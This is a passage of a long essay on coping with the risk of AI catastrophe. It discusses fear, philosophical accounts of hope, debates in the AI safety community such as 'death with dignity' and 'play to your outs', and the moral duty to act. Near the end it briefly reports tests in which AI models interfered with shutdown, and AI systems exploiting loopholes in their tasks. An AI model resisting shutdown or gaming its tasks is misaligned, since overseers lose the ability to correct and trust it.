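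| It will turn out to be good | Tolerating more risk; more support for extreme action |

Evangelicals and Muslims were especially likely to expect a divine cause and a good outcome. People without a religion expected neither, and felt the end was further away. But every group thought humans would play a part. StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% in how much risk they could tolerate. These are large shares for a survey of this kind, though most of the variation had other sources.

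The last row of the table shows that people who welcome the end of the world tend to want drastic measures against the things that threaten it, which puzzled the researchers. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*, reports that the pattern remained after controlling for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. The choice of measures may partly explain it, since someone who would be glad to see the present order end might well support overthrowing the government, whatever reason the question gives.

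The study is correlational, so it can't show that beliefs about the end of the world cause any of these attitudes. Some other trait might lead people both to expect the end and to see danger everywhere, although the results held after the researchers controlled for neuroticism and conservatism. They measured beliefs and support for drastic action, but not fear or whether people took such action. Support for martial law is also poor evidence that someone is responding well to a threat. Still, the results make it hard to argue that people who expect the end simply give up. Many of them wanted more action, and who they thought would cause the end seemed to matter as much as how soon they expected it.

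### When fear fits the danger

Fear fits a situation when something a person cares about is in real danger and the fear is roughly in proportion to that danger. It doesn't have to be useful to fit. A passenger in a falling aeroplane has every reason to be afraid even if fear can't help her, while a child's groundless terror of a dog may happen to keep him out of a busy road.

By this standard, almost any serious estimate of the risk from AI makes some fear fitting. A risk of 0.07% a year is about the same as an American eighteen-year-old's chance of dying within the year from any cause. Few people think an eighteen-year-old should spend every day afraid of dying, or even a sixty-year-old, whose yearly risk is about 1%. Extinction would kill everyone else too, so it deserves more concern than an equal risk to oneself. But a danger can warrant fear and precautions without requiring anyone to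 feel afraid all the time.

Fear misleads people most about probability. In an experiment published in 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. Other participants would pay a median of $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. The shock seems to have frightened people about equally whatever its probability, whereas the prospect of losing money left them calm enough to take the probability into account. Someone who pictures her children dying because of AI may likewise be about as frightened by a 1% chance as by a 30% chance, even though she should plan differently for each.

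Fear also spreads from one subject to another. In the 1980s Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that people who had read a newspaper story about one person's death gave higher estimates of deaths from many causes, including ones unrelated to the story. Anyone who estimates the risk from AI just after reading about a war should probably estimate it again on another day.

Acting out of fear can be more dangerous than the thing people are afraid of. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year, several times the number of people who died aboard the hijacked planes. Other researchers dispute the exact figure, but driving is far more dangerous per mile than flying. On a smaller scale, someone who empties her pension after reading a frightening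 headline could also harm herself. She would pay the tax and the penalty immediately, on the basis of a headline that is weak evidence about the next thirty years.

Other people can use fear too, and not always to argue for caution. AI companies often argue that a less responsible company or country will build superintelligence if they don't, so fear of AI becomes a reason to build it faster. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Mudd quotes, has written that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", which also appeals to fear to argue for speed. Governments can use fear to seek emergency powers, and campaigners can use it to raise donations.

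A frightening claim can still be true. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to Nature's editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less evidence people should need before they take it seriously. That is a sound reason to investigate a danger, but people can investigate it without accepting the remedy proposed with the warning. American officials in 2002 were right that a nuclear attack would be terrible, but the weapons inspectors could have kept looking. Someone frightened by a claim about AI can ask whether the action it recommends would reduce the danger, and what she would lose by waiting a week. If someone tells her she can't wait that long, she has more reason to check.

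## What kind of hope is reasonable?

Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, resigned and wrote in September 2026 that AI "has the potential to kill us all". He also said he was optimistic that people could still develop AI safely (Wu, 2026, *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post*). His new job was at a non-profit that trains people in AI safety.

His fear and his hope don't conflict, because both depend on not knowing how things will turn out. The Roman philosopher Seneca compared fear and hope to a prisoner and the guard handcuffed to him. He advised giving up both and living in the present, which is hard for anyone who has to make decisions about a pension or a child.

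### Hope and optimism

Philosophers usually start from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) calls the standard account. A person hopes for an outcome if she wants it and thinks it possible but not certain. Nobody hopes that the sun rose yesterday, because everybody knows it did. A man can wish he could fly by flapping his arms, but he can't hope to. The outcome may be very unlikely, like a miraculous recovery. It can also be in the past, as when people hope that a friend did not suffer before dying.

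An optimist thinks the good outcome is more likely than not, or more likely than other people think on the same evidence. So someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years is an optimist about the decade, even if she is frightened. If she put humanity's chance of survival at 5%, she couldn't be an optimist, but she could still hope.

The standard account leaves something out, though. In an example from the philosopher Adrienne Martin, two cancer patients join a trial of an experimental drug. Both badly want to live and know that the drug has less than a 1% chance of curing them. Alan joined mainly to help future patients, while Bess says the chance of being the one it cures keeps her going. They have the same desire and accept the same odds, so the standard account implies that they hope equally. It also implies that a third patient with the same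 desire and estimate would hope as much as they do, even after falling into despair.

### What Bess has that Alan lacks

The philosopher Luc Bovens suggests that people who hope also spend time imagining the outcome. Bess, for example, pictures herself well again. But a patient in despair may picture recovering just as often and feel worse each time. Andrew Chignell therefore looks at what people attend to. Bess thinks of her recovery as something that could happen, while the despairing patient thinks of it as something that almost certainly won't.

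Another proposal, from Ariel Meirav, is that hope depends on how people see the outside factor that decides the outcome, such as nature, fate or God. They hope if they see it as good and despair if they don't. This could explain why someone who trusts governments to restrain AI companies feels hopeful when a neighbour who accepts the same odds does not. But the proposal fits other cases badly. People hope to win the lottery without thinking the lottery is on their side, and dissidents hope for change under governments they consider wicked.

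The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit was more interested in how hope keeps people going when the odds are poor. He thinks the standard account describes only a superficial kind of hope. Substantial hope, in his view, means acting as if the outcome were certain or had a good chance of happening. He compares it to precaution. A householder who thinks a burglary unlikely still locks the door as if a burglar were coming. Bess might likewise book a holiday for next summer.

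Martin objects that hopeful people usually accept the odds as they are and consider them good enough to try, rather than pretending they are better. On her account, Bess makes two judgements that Alan doesn't. She thinks that a 1% chance is no reason to avoid planning for a recovery or daydreaming about one, and she treats her wish to recover as a reason to do these things. Critics reply that this makes hope too deliberate, because people sometimes catch themselves hoping for something they think they shouldn't hope for, such as a former partner's return.

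That criticism is fair, but Martin's account is still the most useful for someone deciding how to live with a threat. A person has little control over the odds of an AI catastrophe and can't easily change what she wants, but she has more control over how much she plans for and thinks about the chance that things go well.

### Reasons to believe and reasons to hope

Only evidence that humanity will survive is a reason to believe that it will. Survival would be wonderful, and believing in it could help someone sleep, but neither fact is evidence. Both can still be reasons to hope, because people can hope for an outcome without taking a view on how likely it is.

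Evidence still limits what people can reasonably hope for. They can't rationally hope for something they know will not happen. Some philosophers, including Darrel Moellendorf and Katie Stockdale, think the outcome must also have some minimum probability. Even if they are right, that condition rules out hope only for people whose forecasts are far gloomier than most, since few researchers put the chance of survival anywhere near zero.

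Whether hope is worth having also depends on what it does. Martin and Pettit mainly have in mind hope that helps people achieve their aims. Bovens adds that hope can be worth having even when a person can't affect the outcome. Imagining a good future is pleasant, and it can teach people what they value. He argues that hope is also part of love, because loving someone involves thinking about how their life might go well. A mother has a reason to hope that her son will reach old age even if she can't make AI any safer.

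Hope can also do harm. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer complained that it makes whatever we wish for look probable. Pursuing one hope also leaves less time for others, or for preparing for disappointment. The American philosopher William James, defending religious faith, asked why anyone should think it worse to be fooled by hope than by fear. Which is worse depends on the decision. Someone who stops saving may end up just as poor whether she stopped because she was sure AI would make everybody rich or because she was sure it would kill everybody.

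### Acting as if the odds were better

Pettit's idea makes most sense when the news keeps changing. Suppose a researcher thinks her safety project has a 5% chance of helping. After a bad week she puts it at 2%, and after a good one at 9%. If she worked only as hard as each week's estimate justified, she would keep stopping and starting, and the project would probably fail for that reason alone. Acting as if it had a decent chance lets her keep working, and she can review her actual estimate every six months to decide whether to continue.

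This works because most of the weekly changes mean little and because her effort affects the result. It becomes wishful thinking if she uses the pretended odds to make a choice that depends on the true ones. Suppose a colleague offers her a place on a project with a 10% chance of helping. If she compares that with the 40% chance she has been pretending her own project has, she will turn down an opportunity twice as good as the one she has. Similarly, a patient can draw strength from imagining that AI will find a cure, but he would be foolish to skip a treatment that works now.

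Pretending can also mislead other people. A charity director who acts as if a campaign will succeed may keep her staff cheerful, but a volunteer considering giving up a career for the campaign needs to know how likely she really thinks it is to succeed.

### Hoping for something nobody can describe

Most hopes are for something definite, such as a cure or a treaty. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the American philosopher Jonathan Lear asked what people can hope for when the way of life that gave them their goals has ended. His example is the Crow, a Native American people who lived by hunting buffalo and won honour in battle. In the nineteenth century they had to move to a reservation, the buffalo disappeared, and the fighting stopped. A young man could no longer be brave in the way his grandfather had been, because nothing he could do would count as that kind of bravery. Plenty Coups, their last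 great chief, said that "nothing happened" after the buffalo went away.

As a boy, Plenty Coups had a dream in which the buffalo vanished and a storm blew down every tree except one, the home of the chickadee, a small bird that learns by listening to others. The elders took it to mean that the Crow should learn from the white settlers to survive. Plenty Coups later urged his people to get an education and went to Washington to defend their land. Lear thinks he trusted that a good life would again become possible for the Crow, although no one could yet say what it would be like. Lear calls this trust radical hope.

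Radical hope suits some of the futures that AI might bring. If AI changes mathematics so much that a mathematician no longer knows what counts as doing well, she can still hope that she or her students will find out. She would be far better off than the Crow, who lost most of their land to people with more power. Their history is also a warning that people who benefit from a loss may find it convenient to recommend hope to those who suffer it.

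Radical hope is no help in the case of extinction, because somebody has to survive to find the new way of living. It is also too vague to guide a choice between two pensions. But it can prevent the mistake of concluding that no good future is possible because every good future one can imagine fails.

### Is despair ever justified?

Philosophers of climate change consider despair because individuals can do so little about the problem. In a 2014 article, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon discussed people who despair because they think cutting their own emissions won't make a difference, and others who despair because they think it can't. She argued that both groups have drawn the wrong conclusion, and that hope is worth keeping partly because it helps people act effectively. Other writers on climate change agree that hope can sustain effort when success is uncertain.

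This is a better argument against complete despair than for any particular amount of hope. Someone may accept that her actions could make a difference and still think the chance is too small to build her life around. And the fact that hope is useful isn't evidence about the odds.

Hope doesn't have to be cheerful. Stockdale points out that members of oppressed groups often hope only to avoid the worst, which she calls "fearful hope". Much of people's hope about AI is probably of this kind. For example, a parent who hopes that nothing terrible will happen by 2035 may get little pleasure from that hope.

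Giving up a specific hope can be reasonable. Calvin Warren argues that Black Americans are pressed to put their hope in a political system that keeps reproducing the racism they hope it will end. Even someone who doesn't accept his whole view can see that a hope can keep people loyal to a method that doesn't work.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, lost a hope like this at Google DeepMind. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he got more than 250 employees to back a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative to a Pentagon contract. He thought the contract lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google signed it, and he announced his resignation in July 2026. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner wrote that many people hope someone powerful will say no when things get bad enough. He had tested that hope for months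 and found that most powerful people had not said no. He stopped relying on their consciences but kept campaigning for safer AI.

### Death with dignity

The best-known argument about hope among people who expect an AI catastrophe began on 1 April 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a post announcing that the institute's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The announcement was an April Fool's joke, but Yudkowsky seriously thought that humanity was not going to solve alignment. He suggested that people try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

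He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so it did not mean accepting death. Any project that doubles those odds earns one point, however low they are. Raising the chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 earns about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second adds about 1,700 times as much to the chance itself. The scale doesn't change which of two projects ranks higher, because the one that leaves humanity with better odds also earns more points. But it changes how the work feels, because a researcher who would otherwise think a tiny increase in a tiny chance wasn't worth working for can see that she has earned points.

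*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains the problem this is meant to solve. People who care about survival but think nothing they do has a decent chance of securing it often do nothing. They may lie in bed depressed or spend a large salary on short-term pleasures. Ideally they would change their psychology, but people have rarely managed that. They could instead persuade themselves that the odds are better, or adopt a goal they can reach. Yudkowsky chose the new goal because he thought false beliefs about the odds would make people choose worse plans.

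Yudkowsky mainly criticized a habit that resembles Pettit's "as if" at its worst. A person with a clever scheme reasons that everyone will die if it fails, so she may as well assume it will work. Then she assumes away the next unwelcome fact too. If she makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, there is only a 0.8% chance that she is planning for the real world. Yudkowsky thought that such people also tend to propose harmful schemes and dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed anyway. He preferred to keep facing the likely outcome and be ready if something unexpectedly went right. He also rejected lying to keep others calm, and he allowed himself to work a little less hard than before.

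Yudkowsky wanted humanity to survive and did not think that strictly impossible, so on the standard account he was hoping. Yet he told readers not to get their hopes up. He is closer to Alan than to Bess, since he worked for humanity's survival without letting his mood depend on it.

Turner objected to this motive later that month in a post against motivation by "dignity points". He thought people would do better to draw motivation directly from what they care about, such as their friends and the future they want. A father seeking treatment for his sick daughter does it for her, and it would be odd if he did it to score well as a father. Another reader doubted that anyone would fight as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted.

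But if the father thinks only about his daughter and every treatment fails, he may be unable to go on. Caring about doing the job well gives him something he can achieve each day. He can have both motives, and probably needs both if the search lasts for years.

### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI and computer security, accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but not his slogan. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he complained that "dying with dignity" makes people think of terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A good player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win her the game, called her "outs", and plays as if one of them might come, because a player who only tries to limit the damage will usually lose anyway. She knows she will probably lose, but she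 stays alert until the game is over.

This is closer to Martin's account of hope than to Pettit's. The player treats her chance of drawing the right card as good enough to plan around, without pretending that it's likely. Ladish wrote that imagining a glorious future helped him get up in the morning, which Bovens would also expect.

Readers pointed out that a Magic player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe. Someone who believes she has found the only way out may ruin other ways out that she hasn't noticed. One commenter imagined a hundred people each following the advice alone and working against one another. Another noted that a plan that does great damage is much easier to invent than one that solves the problem, so the slogan could do harm even if it misled only a few readers.

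Ladish replied that the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to make good plans. A leading alignment researcher had told him about losing motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure. Ladish admitted that he didn't know of any outs, only of some things an out might require. He was very confident that the dignity slogan was bad for him, but much less sure that his own slogan would suit other people.

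Neither man had evidence beyond his own experience and a few conversations, so a reader can only try each slogan and see which helps. The objections to Ladish's version suggest that people should not treat a plan as an out if they would keep it secret because others might object.

Both slogans are for people who think humanity will very likely die out. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, disputed that assumption in *Success without dignity*. He argued that humanity might survive through luck even if it handled AI badly, and that the odds of survival were high enough for ordinary improvements to matter. If he is right, people don't need to measure their work in units of dignity to see its point, and someone who expects only a 10% chance of extinction has even less need to.

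### What they have done since 2022

Yudkowsky's forecast stayed grim, but he became more active in public. In 2023 he wrote an article for *Time* magazine calling for an international halt to large AI training runs. He later said that not even trying to say what ought to be done would have lacked dignity. MIRI (2024) described a strategy that included trying to influence policy and public opinion, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His example shows that someone can expect failure and keep working, though he may be unusual.

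Ladish went on to lead Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In 2025 it reported that, in tests, some models had interfered with attempts to shut them down. Such demonstrations might persuade governments to act, which would count as an out in his sense.

Turner has grown more hopeful about some aspects of AI and more worried about others. After he debated the podcast host Liron Shapira in August 2026, Shapira reported in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Turner thought technical research on alignment was going better than expected. But in online comments that year, Turner wrote that AI systems were exploiting loopholes in their tasks far more than he had expected. He also thought it more likely than he had in 2022 that reward would become their main aim. On 23 October he put the chance that AI kills humanity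 within ten years at one in three, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). That figure and the 25% in Shapira's title may not measure the same thing, because people often use "doom" for outcomes other than extinction.

On either figure, Turner thinks humanity will probably survive, so he is an optimist in that narrow sense. But he still told NDTV that OpenAI and Anthropic should each slow down on their own, and that the United States and China would have to coordinate.

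### Do hopeful people do more?

Climate researchers have tested whether hope leads people to act or lets them relax. Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, argued that it depends on the kind of hope. She distinguished constructive hope, which is based on what people can do and what others are already doing about the problem, from denial-based hope, which is based on the idea that the problem is exaggerated. In a 2012 study, she surveyed 723 Swedish teenagers and 381 young adults. Those with more constructive hope reported doing more for the environment, such as saving energy at home, even after she allowed for their values, their knowledge and the influence of friends and family. Those with more denial-based hope reported doing less.

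In 2019, Jennifer Marlon and colleagues found a similar division among Americans. People were more willing to support climate policies and get involved in politics if they drew hope from seeing others act, or if they worried that humanity might not do enough, which the researchers called constructive doubt. They were less willing if they trusted God or nature to solve the problem, or thought nothing could be done. The most active people therefore seem to combine hope with worry, as Chughtai does.

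In a 2023 meta-analysis, *Hopium or empowering hope?*, Nathaniel Geiger and two colleagues found that more hopeful people were, on average, more engaged with climate change. This counts against the fear that hope makes people passive. But most studies of hope and engagement compare people at a single time, so the link may arise because joining a campaign makes people hopeful, rather than the other way round.

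The way psychologists measure hope can also inflate the link. Charles Snyder's theory, the most influential in the field, defines hope as the sense that one can find ways to reach one's goals and has the determination to follow them. This is close to efficacy, and we would expect people who feel capable of acting to act more. A study that uses this definition provides little evidence about someone like Bess, who hopes for a result she can hardly influence.

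The experimental evidence is less encouraging. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported in 2016 that an upbeat message about progress on carbon emissions made people less motivated to reduce them, apparently because it made the danger seem smaller. In three experiments published in 2019, Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues found that hope helped people cope with their feelings about climate change but did not clearly make them more willing to join collective action.

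The largest test, which Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published in 2024, had 59,440 participants in 63 countries. It compared eleven short interventions, one of which described collective action that had succeeded in the past. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, but by only 2.6 percentage points. A gloomy text about the effects of climate change raised willingness to share information on social media by 12.1 points. To measure effort, the researchers gave participants a tedious number-checking task and had trees planted for those who completed it. No intervention led people to do more of the task, and several led them to do less.

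A few minutes of reading is a weak test of hopes that people form over years, so these results don't refute Ojala. But they suggest that giving people a hopeful message is not enough to make them act. Her findings may also apply less well to AI. A Swedish teenager worried about the climate can turn down the heating, but constructive hope about superintelligence has to rest mostly on other people's work.

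## May one carry on with ordinary life, or is there a duty to act?

If hope about superintelligence depends mostly on other people's work, someone who doesn't work on AI might leave the problem to them and get on with her life. The best-known defence of doing so is C. S. Lewis's essay *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948). Lewis, a Christian writer and novelist, wrote it for people frightened of the atomic bomb, and people frightened of AI have revived it. In 2026 Michael Sacasas, who writes about technology, read its most famous passage on American radio in WBOI's *AI has sparked anxiety*.

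### Bathing the children and playing darts

Lewis told his readers to live as they would have lived when plague came to London almost every year, or when Vikings might land any night. He argued that everyone was going to die anyway, many of them painfully, and that the atomic bomb only added one more way to die early. If it came, he wanted people to be "doing sensible and human things" at the time, such as teaching, bathing the children or playing darts with friends. He thought they need not let the bomb dominate their minds, even though it might kill them.

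This is a good answer to panic. Spending an evening imagining the bomb wastes the evening whether or not the bomb falls. But the phrase "one more chance" of death leaves out how large the chance is. An extinction risk of 1% a year would make an American eighteen-year-old about fifteen times as likely to die within the year. If a drug added that much risk, nobody would tell her to ignore it because the world was already dangerous.

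The argument also does not excuse people from reducing a danger when they can. Lewis's list of familiar dangers includes syphilis, paralysis and railway accidents. By 1948 doctors were curing syphilis with penicillin, and engineers had spent a century improving railway signals and brakes. A polio vaccine followed in 1955. Somebody had to work on reducing each of these dangers, though most people could carry on with ordinary life in the meantime. During the Covid pandemic, a writer who recommended the essay on the website of WVOK, an American radio station, added that readers should not give up masks and hand washing.

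Lewis expected readers to answer that they were worried about the end of civilisation, not their own deaths. He replied that physics rules out a permanent future for life anyway. He compared nature to a sinking ship. Passengers who remember that it is sinking will be less agitated by news that the boiler might explode than those who expected it to reach port, though he admitted that none would be indifferent.

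A reader of an online copy rightly objected that it matters a great deal if humanity ends thousands or millions of times sooner than it otherwise would. The passengers still have meals to eat and children to raise before the ship goes down, and an explosion would take all of that from everyone at once. The comparison also leaves out that somebody on board may be able to mend the boiler, although nobody can stop the ship from sinking. That difference matters most to someone wondering whether to act.

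Much of the essay is an argument for religion. Lewis claimed that love and music would be illusions if nature were all that exists, and concluded that people must be spirits from somewhere else. Readers who reject this can still take his advice to carry on with ordinary life. They may also find his view useful that nobody should put survival first, not even the survival of the species. He thought survival was worth having only "by honourable and merciful means", and that a determination to survive by any means was especially likely to destroy a species. On this view, a person could have a duty to campaign against superintelligence but would not be free to lie or use violence for the cause.

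### What could one person change?

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, even if it ruins her clothes, because she can prevent something very bad by giving up very little. The same argument seems to give people even more reason to help save eight billion people from advanced AI. But the person at the pond can see what to do and knows it will work, while someone worried about AI may not know what would help.

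We can roughly estimate what one person could achieve by multiplying three numbers: the eight billion people alive, the amount by which some joint effort would lower the chance of extinction, and the person's share of that effort. For a vote, the joint effort is electing the safer candidate, and the share is the chance that one vote decides the result. Statisticians put this chance at about 1 in 60 million for the average American in the 2008 presidential election. If an effort costs a billion dollars, a $1,000 donation is a 1 in a million share. If it takes the work of 10,000 people, one person's career is a 1 in 10,000 share.

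| Action | One person's share | Expected lives saved if the effort lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points | Expected lives saved if it lowers the risk by 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for the safer candidate | 1 in 60 million | 0.001 | 1.3 |
| Giving $1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.08 | 80 |
| Changing career | 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 8,000 |

The last two columns differ only in a guess about how much the joint effort would achieve, but their results differ a thousandfold. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so $1,000 given to them saves about 0.2 lives. Given to AI safety, the same money would save 400 times as many lives on the hopeful guess and less than half as many on the cautious one. Counting future generations would raise the figures for AI but wouldn't show which guess was closer to the truth.

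The figures in the table also depend on the effort doing good. In *A simple argument for trying less hard*, Elias Schmied (2026) lists ways it might do harm. Badly designed laws could make things worse, activists could turn people against their cause, and safety research could make AI more capable. Concern about AI safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that now worry safety campaigners most. Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky, who thinks the odds that such work does good rather than harm are worse than 51 to 49, though he is still excited to do it. At 51 to 49, if the possible good and harm are equal in size, the 8,000 lives in the table fall to 160 and the 8 lives to 0.16.

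Voting is easy to justify on any of these figures, because it takes an hour and elections also decide many other things. Changing career is much harder to justify on the figures alone. Even on the hopeful guess, a career change would lower a person's own chance of dying by only one in a million, so anyone who makes one needs a reason other than self-preservation.

### The demandingness objection

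Singer's reasoning has no obvious stopping point. Once someone has given $1,000, the next $1,000 would do nearly as much good. Many philosophers object that a moral theory must be mistaken if following it would take over a person's whole life. Susan Wolf argued in 1982 that a perfect "moral saint" would have no time to read novels, play the oboe or improve a backhand, and that people should not aspire to such a life. Samuel Scheffler argued the same year that people may give their own projects more weight than an impartial observer would. If Lewis's tennis players could be campaigning instead, they need a permission of this kind to keep playing.

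People who try to do all the good they can face this problem in practice. *Escaping the anxiety trap* compares their aim to pursuing infinity, because however much they do today, about as much remains undone. It advises them to draw a line and concentrate on what lies above it. In *You're Enough*, a productivity coach admires people who give away half their income but doesn't expect it of anyone, and still deeply respects someone who gives a tenth. On this view, an act can be admirable without being a duty.

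The objection is based on the burden on the person who helps, and leaves out the harm to people who go without help. A drowning child's parents would not accept a tennis match as an excuse for failing to rescue their child. Most people also think emergencies are exceptions to the usual limits on what people must give up for others. Doctors work through the night after a train crash, and in the Second World War the British put up with rationing, the blackout and conscription. If AI might kill everyone within ten years, perhaps the usual limits don't apply.

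But people accept heavy demands in an emergency partly because they expect it to end, and with AI they can't be sure it will. And if the number of lives at stake is enough to make an emergency, the world is always in one. About 13,000 children under five die every day, many from causes that doctors know how to prevent. An exception for emergencies would then apply every day, which would remove the ordinary limits on what people must do for others.

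In wartime it also matters that everyone shares the burden. The philosopher Liam Murphy argued that people need do only what would be their fair share if everyone else did theirs. If the world needed to spend $100 billion a year to make AI safe, that would be less than 0.1% of its income, and a proportional share for someone who earns $50,000 a year would be under $50. Murphy's view seems wrong if two children are drowning in the pond and the other passer-by walks on, because it would let you save one child and leave the second to drown. It is more plausible for a burden that could last decades, and even a fair share is more than most people do now.

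### What to suspend in an emergency

Anna Salamon, co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, kept meeting people who had put parts of their lives on hold because of AI. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), she asks when this makes sense.

Her answer depends first on how long the emergency lasts. People can get more done today by skipping sleep, meals and exercise, or by running up debts and calling in favours, but they will get less done later. Staying up may make sense for someone with five hours to solve a problem, but someone with a year will get more done by sleeping.

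Whether people should give up ordinary life also depends on how well they know what to do. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage knows what the money is for, so she may sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job. When nobody has a reliable plan, it is a mistake to give up health, friendships and curiosity for a narrow task that may turn out not to matter. Those are more likely than the task to be useful once someone discovers what would help.

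Salamon thought AI was a long and poorly understood emergency. She would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or after more than thirty. She wanted people to do the safety work that was clearly useful, but also to keep their hobbies, study science, learn to finish projects together and pursue love and children. She noted that a brush with death can make some people drop trivial obligations and attend to what they care about. To distinguish this from harmful sacrifice, she suggested looking at people's daily habits. Starting to exercise and facing awkward conversations are signs that someone is building strength for later. Living on stimulants and having no time to read are signs that they are using it up.

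Forecasts have become more urgent since then, but even the three years in Paul Christiano's warning is too long to go without rest or friends. Salamon told one commenter that her advice would probably hold even if powerful AI were five years away. Evan Hubinger says Anthropic still has no plan for aligning a superintelligence.

### Would some people do better to burn out?

Buck Shlegeris, who now runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggested in the comments that a lot of burnout might be worth it. Some people, he said, are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. They could try working that much and leave the field if they couldn't keep it up. He added that early work might count for more, since many others would join later. He said he was very unsure of this.

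Salamon agreed that working to exhaustion would make sense if everything depended on one engineering project over the next year or two. But she thought safety research needed people who notice when a project has stopped making sense, and exhausted people are bad at that. Researchers also become more useful with experience. In 2009 she told herself to work hard for five or ten years, after which so many others would have joined that she would hardly matter. Thirteen years later, she thought she still mattered. Her case against burnout is stronger for research than for routine work with a deadline, where long hours may get more done.

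Rob Bensinger, who worked at Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, liked the post but thought many people needed to hear nearly the opposite, that they were asking too little of themselves. He also objected to treating AI and daily life as separate. Parents who save for college want their children to live long enough to attend, he argued, so preventing a catastrophe is part of the same goal and not a sacrifice. The goal is the same, but one parent can change the odds so little that her children may lose more from her extra hours of safety work than they gain.

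Around 2016, Salamon wanted a child but decided to wait because she expected powerful AI soon and thought her work could help. She consulted friends and examined her own feelings, and for years the decision seemed to have gone well. Then she fell into a "bleached out depression" and found it hard to care about anything. She concluded that people who set aside their deepest goals may lose the ability to care about the future they are trying to save. One case can't establish this, and people who never wanted children may not suffer the same loss.

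Other commenters questioned how common the problem was. When one asked for numbers, Salamon could name five people who had told her, unprompted, that worrying about AI or doing good had cost them their hobbies or intellectual interests, and about twenty more who she suspected had lost theirs the same way. Another asked whether such people would have neglected themselves anyway. Ben Pace, who helps run the forum, blamed burnout mostly on bad working conditions and unfulfilled promises of community. He also thought much ordinary leisure was just messing about and didn't build anyone's strength. Another commenter asked how an hour of Egyptology could reduce AI risk more than an hour of thinking about AI. It might for someone who has already spent sixty hours on AI that week, though probably not for someone who has spent none.

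### Alarm as a trap

Some people in these circles warn against constant alarm. Salamon pointed out that claims of an emergency tend to spread whether or not they are true, because everyone who hears one has a reason to pass it on. She advised treating demands for urgent sacrifice as cautiously as people already treat strangers who want money. Pace admitted that he found emergencies attractive because a person fighting a fire has no difficult choices to make. Another commenter argued that the body's alarm system evolved for threats that last seconds or minutes, so anyone who panics about a danger years away is reacting as if it were immediate.

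The boldest version compares alarm about AI to alcoholism. On this account, the dread distracts people from some older pain, which they must face before they can do any good. Others in the community replied that they felt no such terror but still expected AI to wipe out humanity. Some added that frightened people have always done valuable work, and that healing oneself first can become as endless a task as saving the world. The source of someone's dread has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

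Schmied adds that people who push themselves very hard find it difficult to admit they may be doing harm, which matters most in a field where good and bad efforts are hard to tell apart. One reader answered that a group can reason well even if its members don't, as a court can when each lawyer argues only one side. Schmied doubted this because nobody gets a verdict on the long-term future. The same reader pointed out that doing less also affects what happens, so it isn't neutral.

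### Citizens and specialists

In the MIT study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 272 experts assigned primary responsibility for most of the risks to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, though they considered the public most vulnerable. Similarly, airline passengers may die if an engine fails, but they aren't expected to inspect it.

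Passengers don't need to check the engine because inspectors do, but according to the study, comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing. Until they exist, ordinary citizens have some duty to press for them by voting, writing to representatives or supporting a campaign. This takes a few hours a year and leaves plenty of time for ordinary life.

Some citizens do far more than vote. *Sam's Shortform* describes how Sam broke down sobbing in the shower one evening at the thought that the world was going to end. Sam then founded a local group of the campaign PauseAI in Phoenix, alone, and handed out flyers despite severe social anxiety. Almost everyone was nice, and Sam ended up having fun. This is admirable, but someone who only votes has done nothing wrong.

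People with relevant skills have a stronger duty, because they can do more. When a passenger collapses on a flight, a doctor on board should help in a way that an accountant need not, but the doctor has no duty to take flights in case someone falls ill. Similarly, a security engineer or a lawyer who understands AI should at least find out whether there is useful work for her, and seriously consider an offer that suits her. Because no one knows much about which efforts help, she may reasonably turn it down for her family or a job she loves.

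### The people who build the systems

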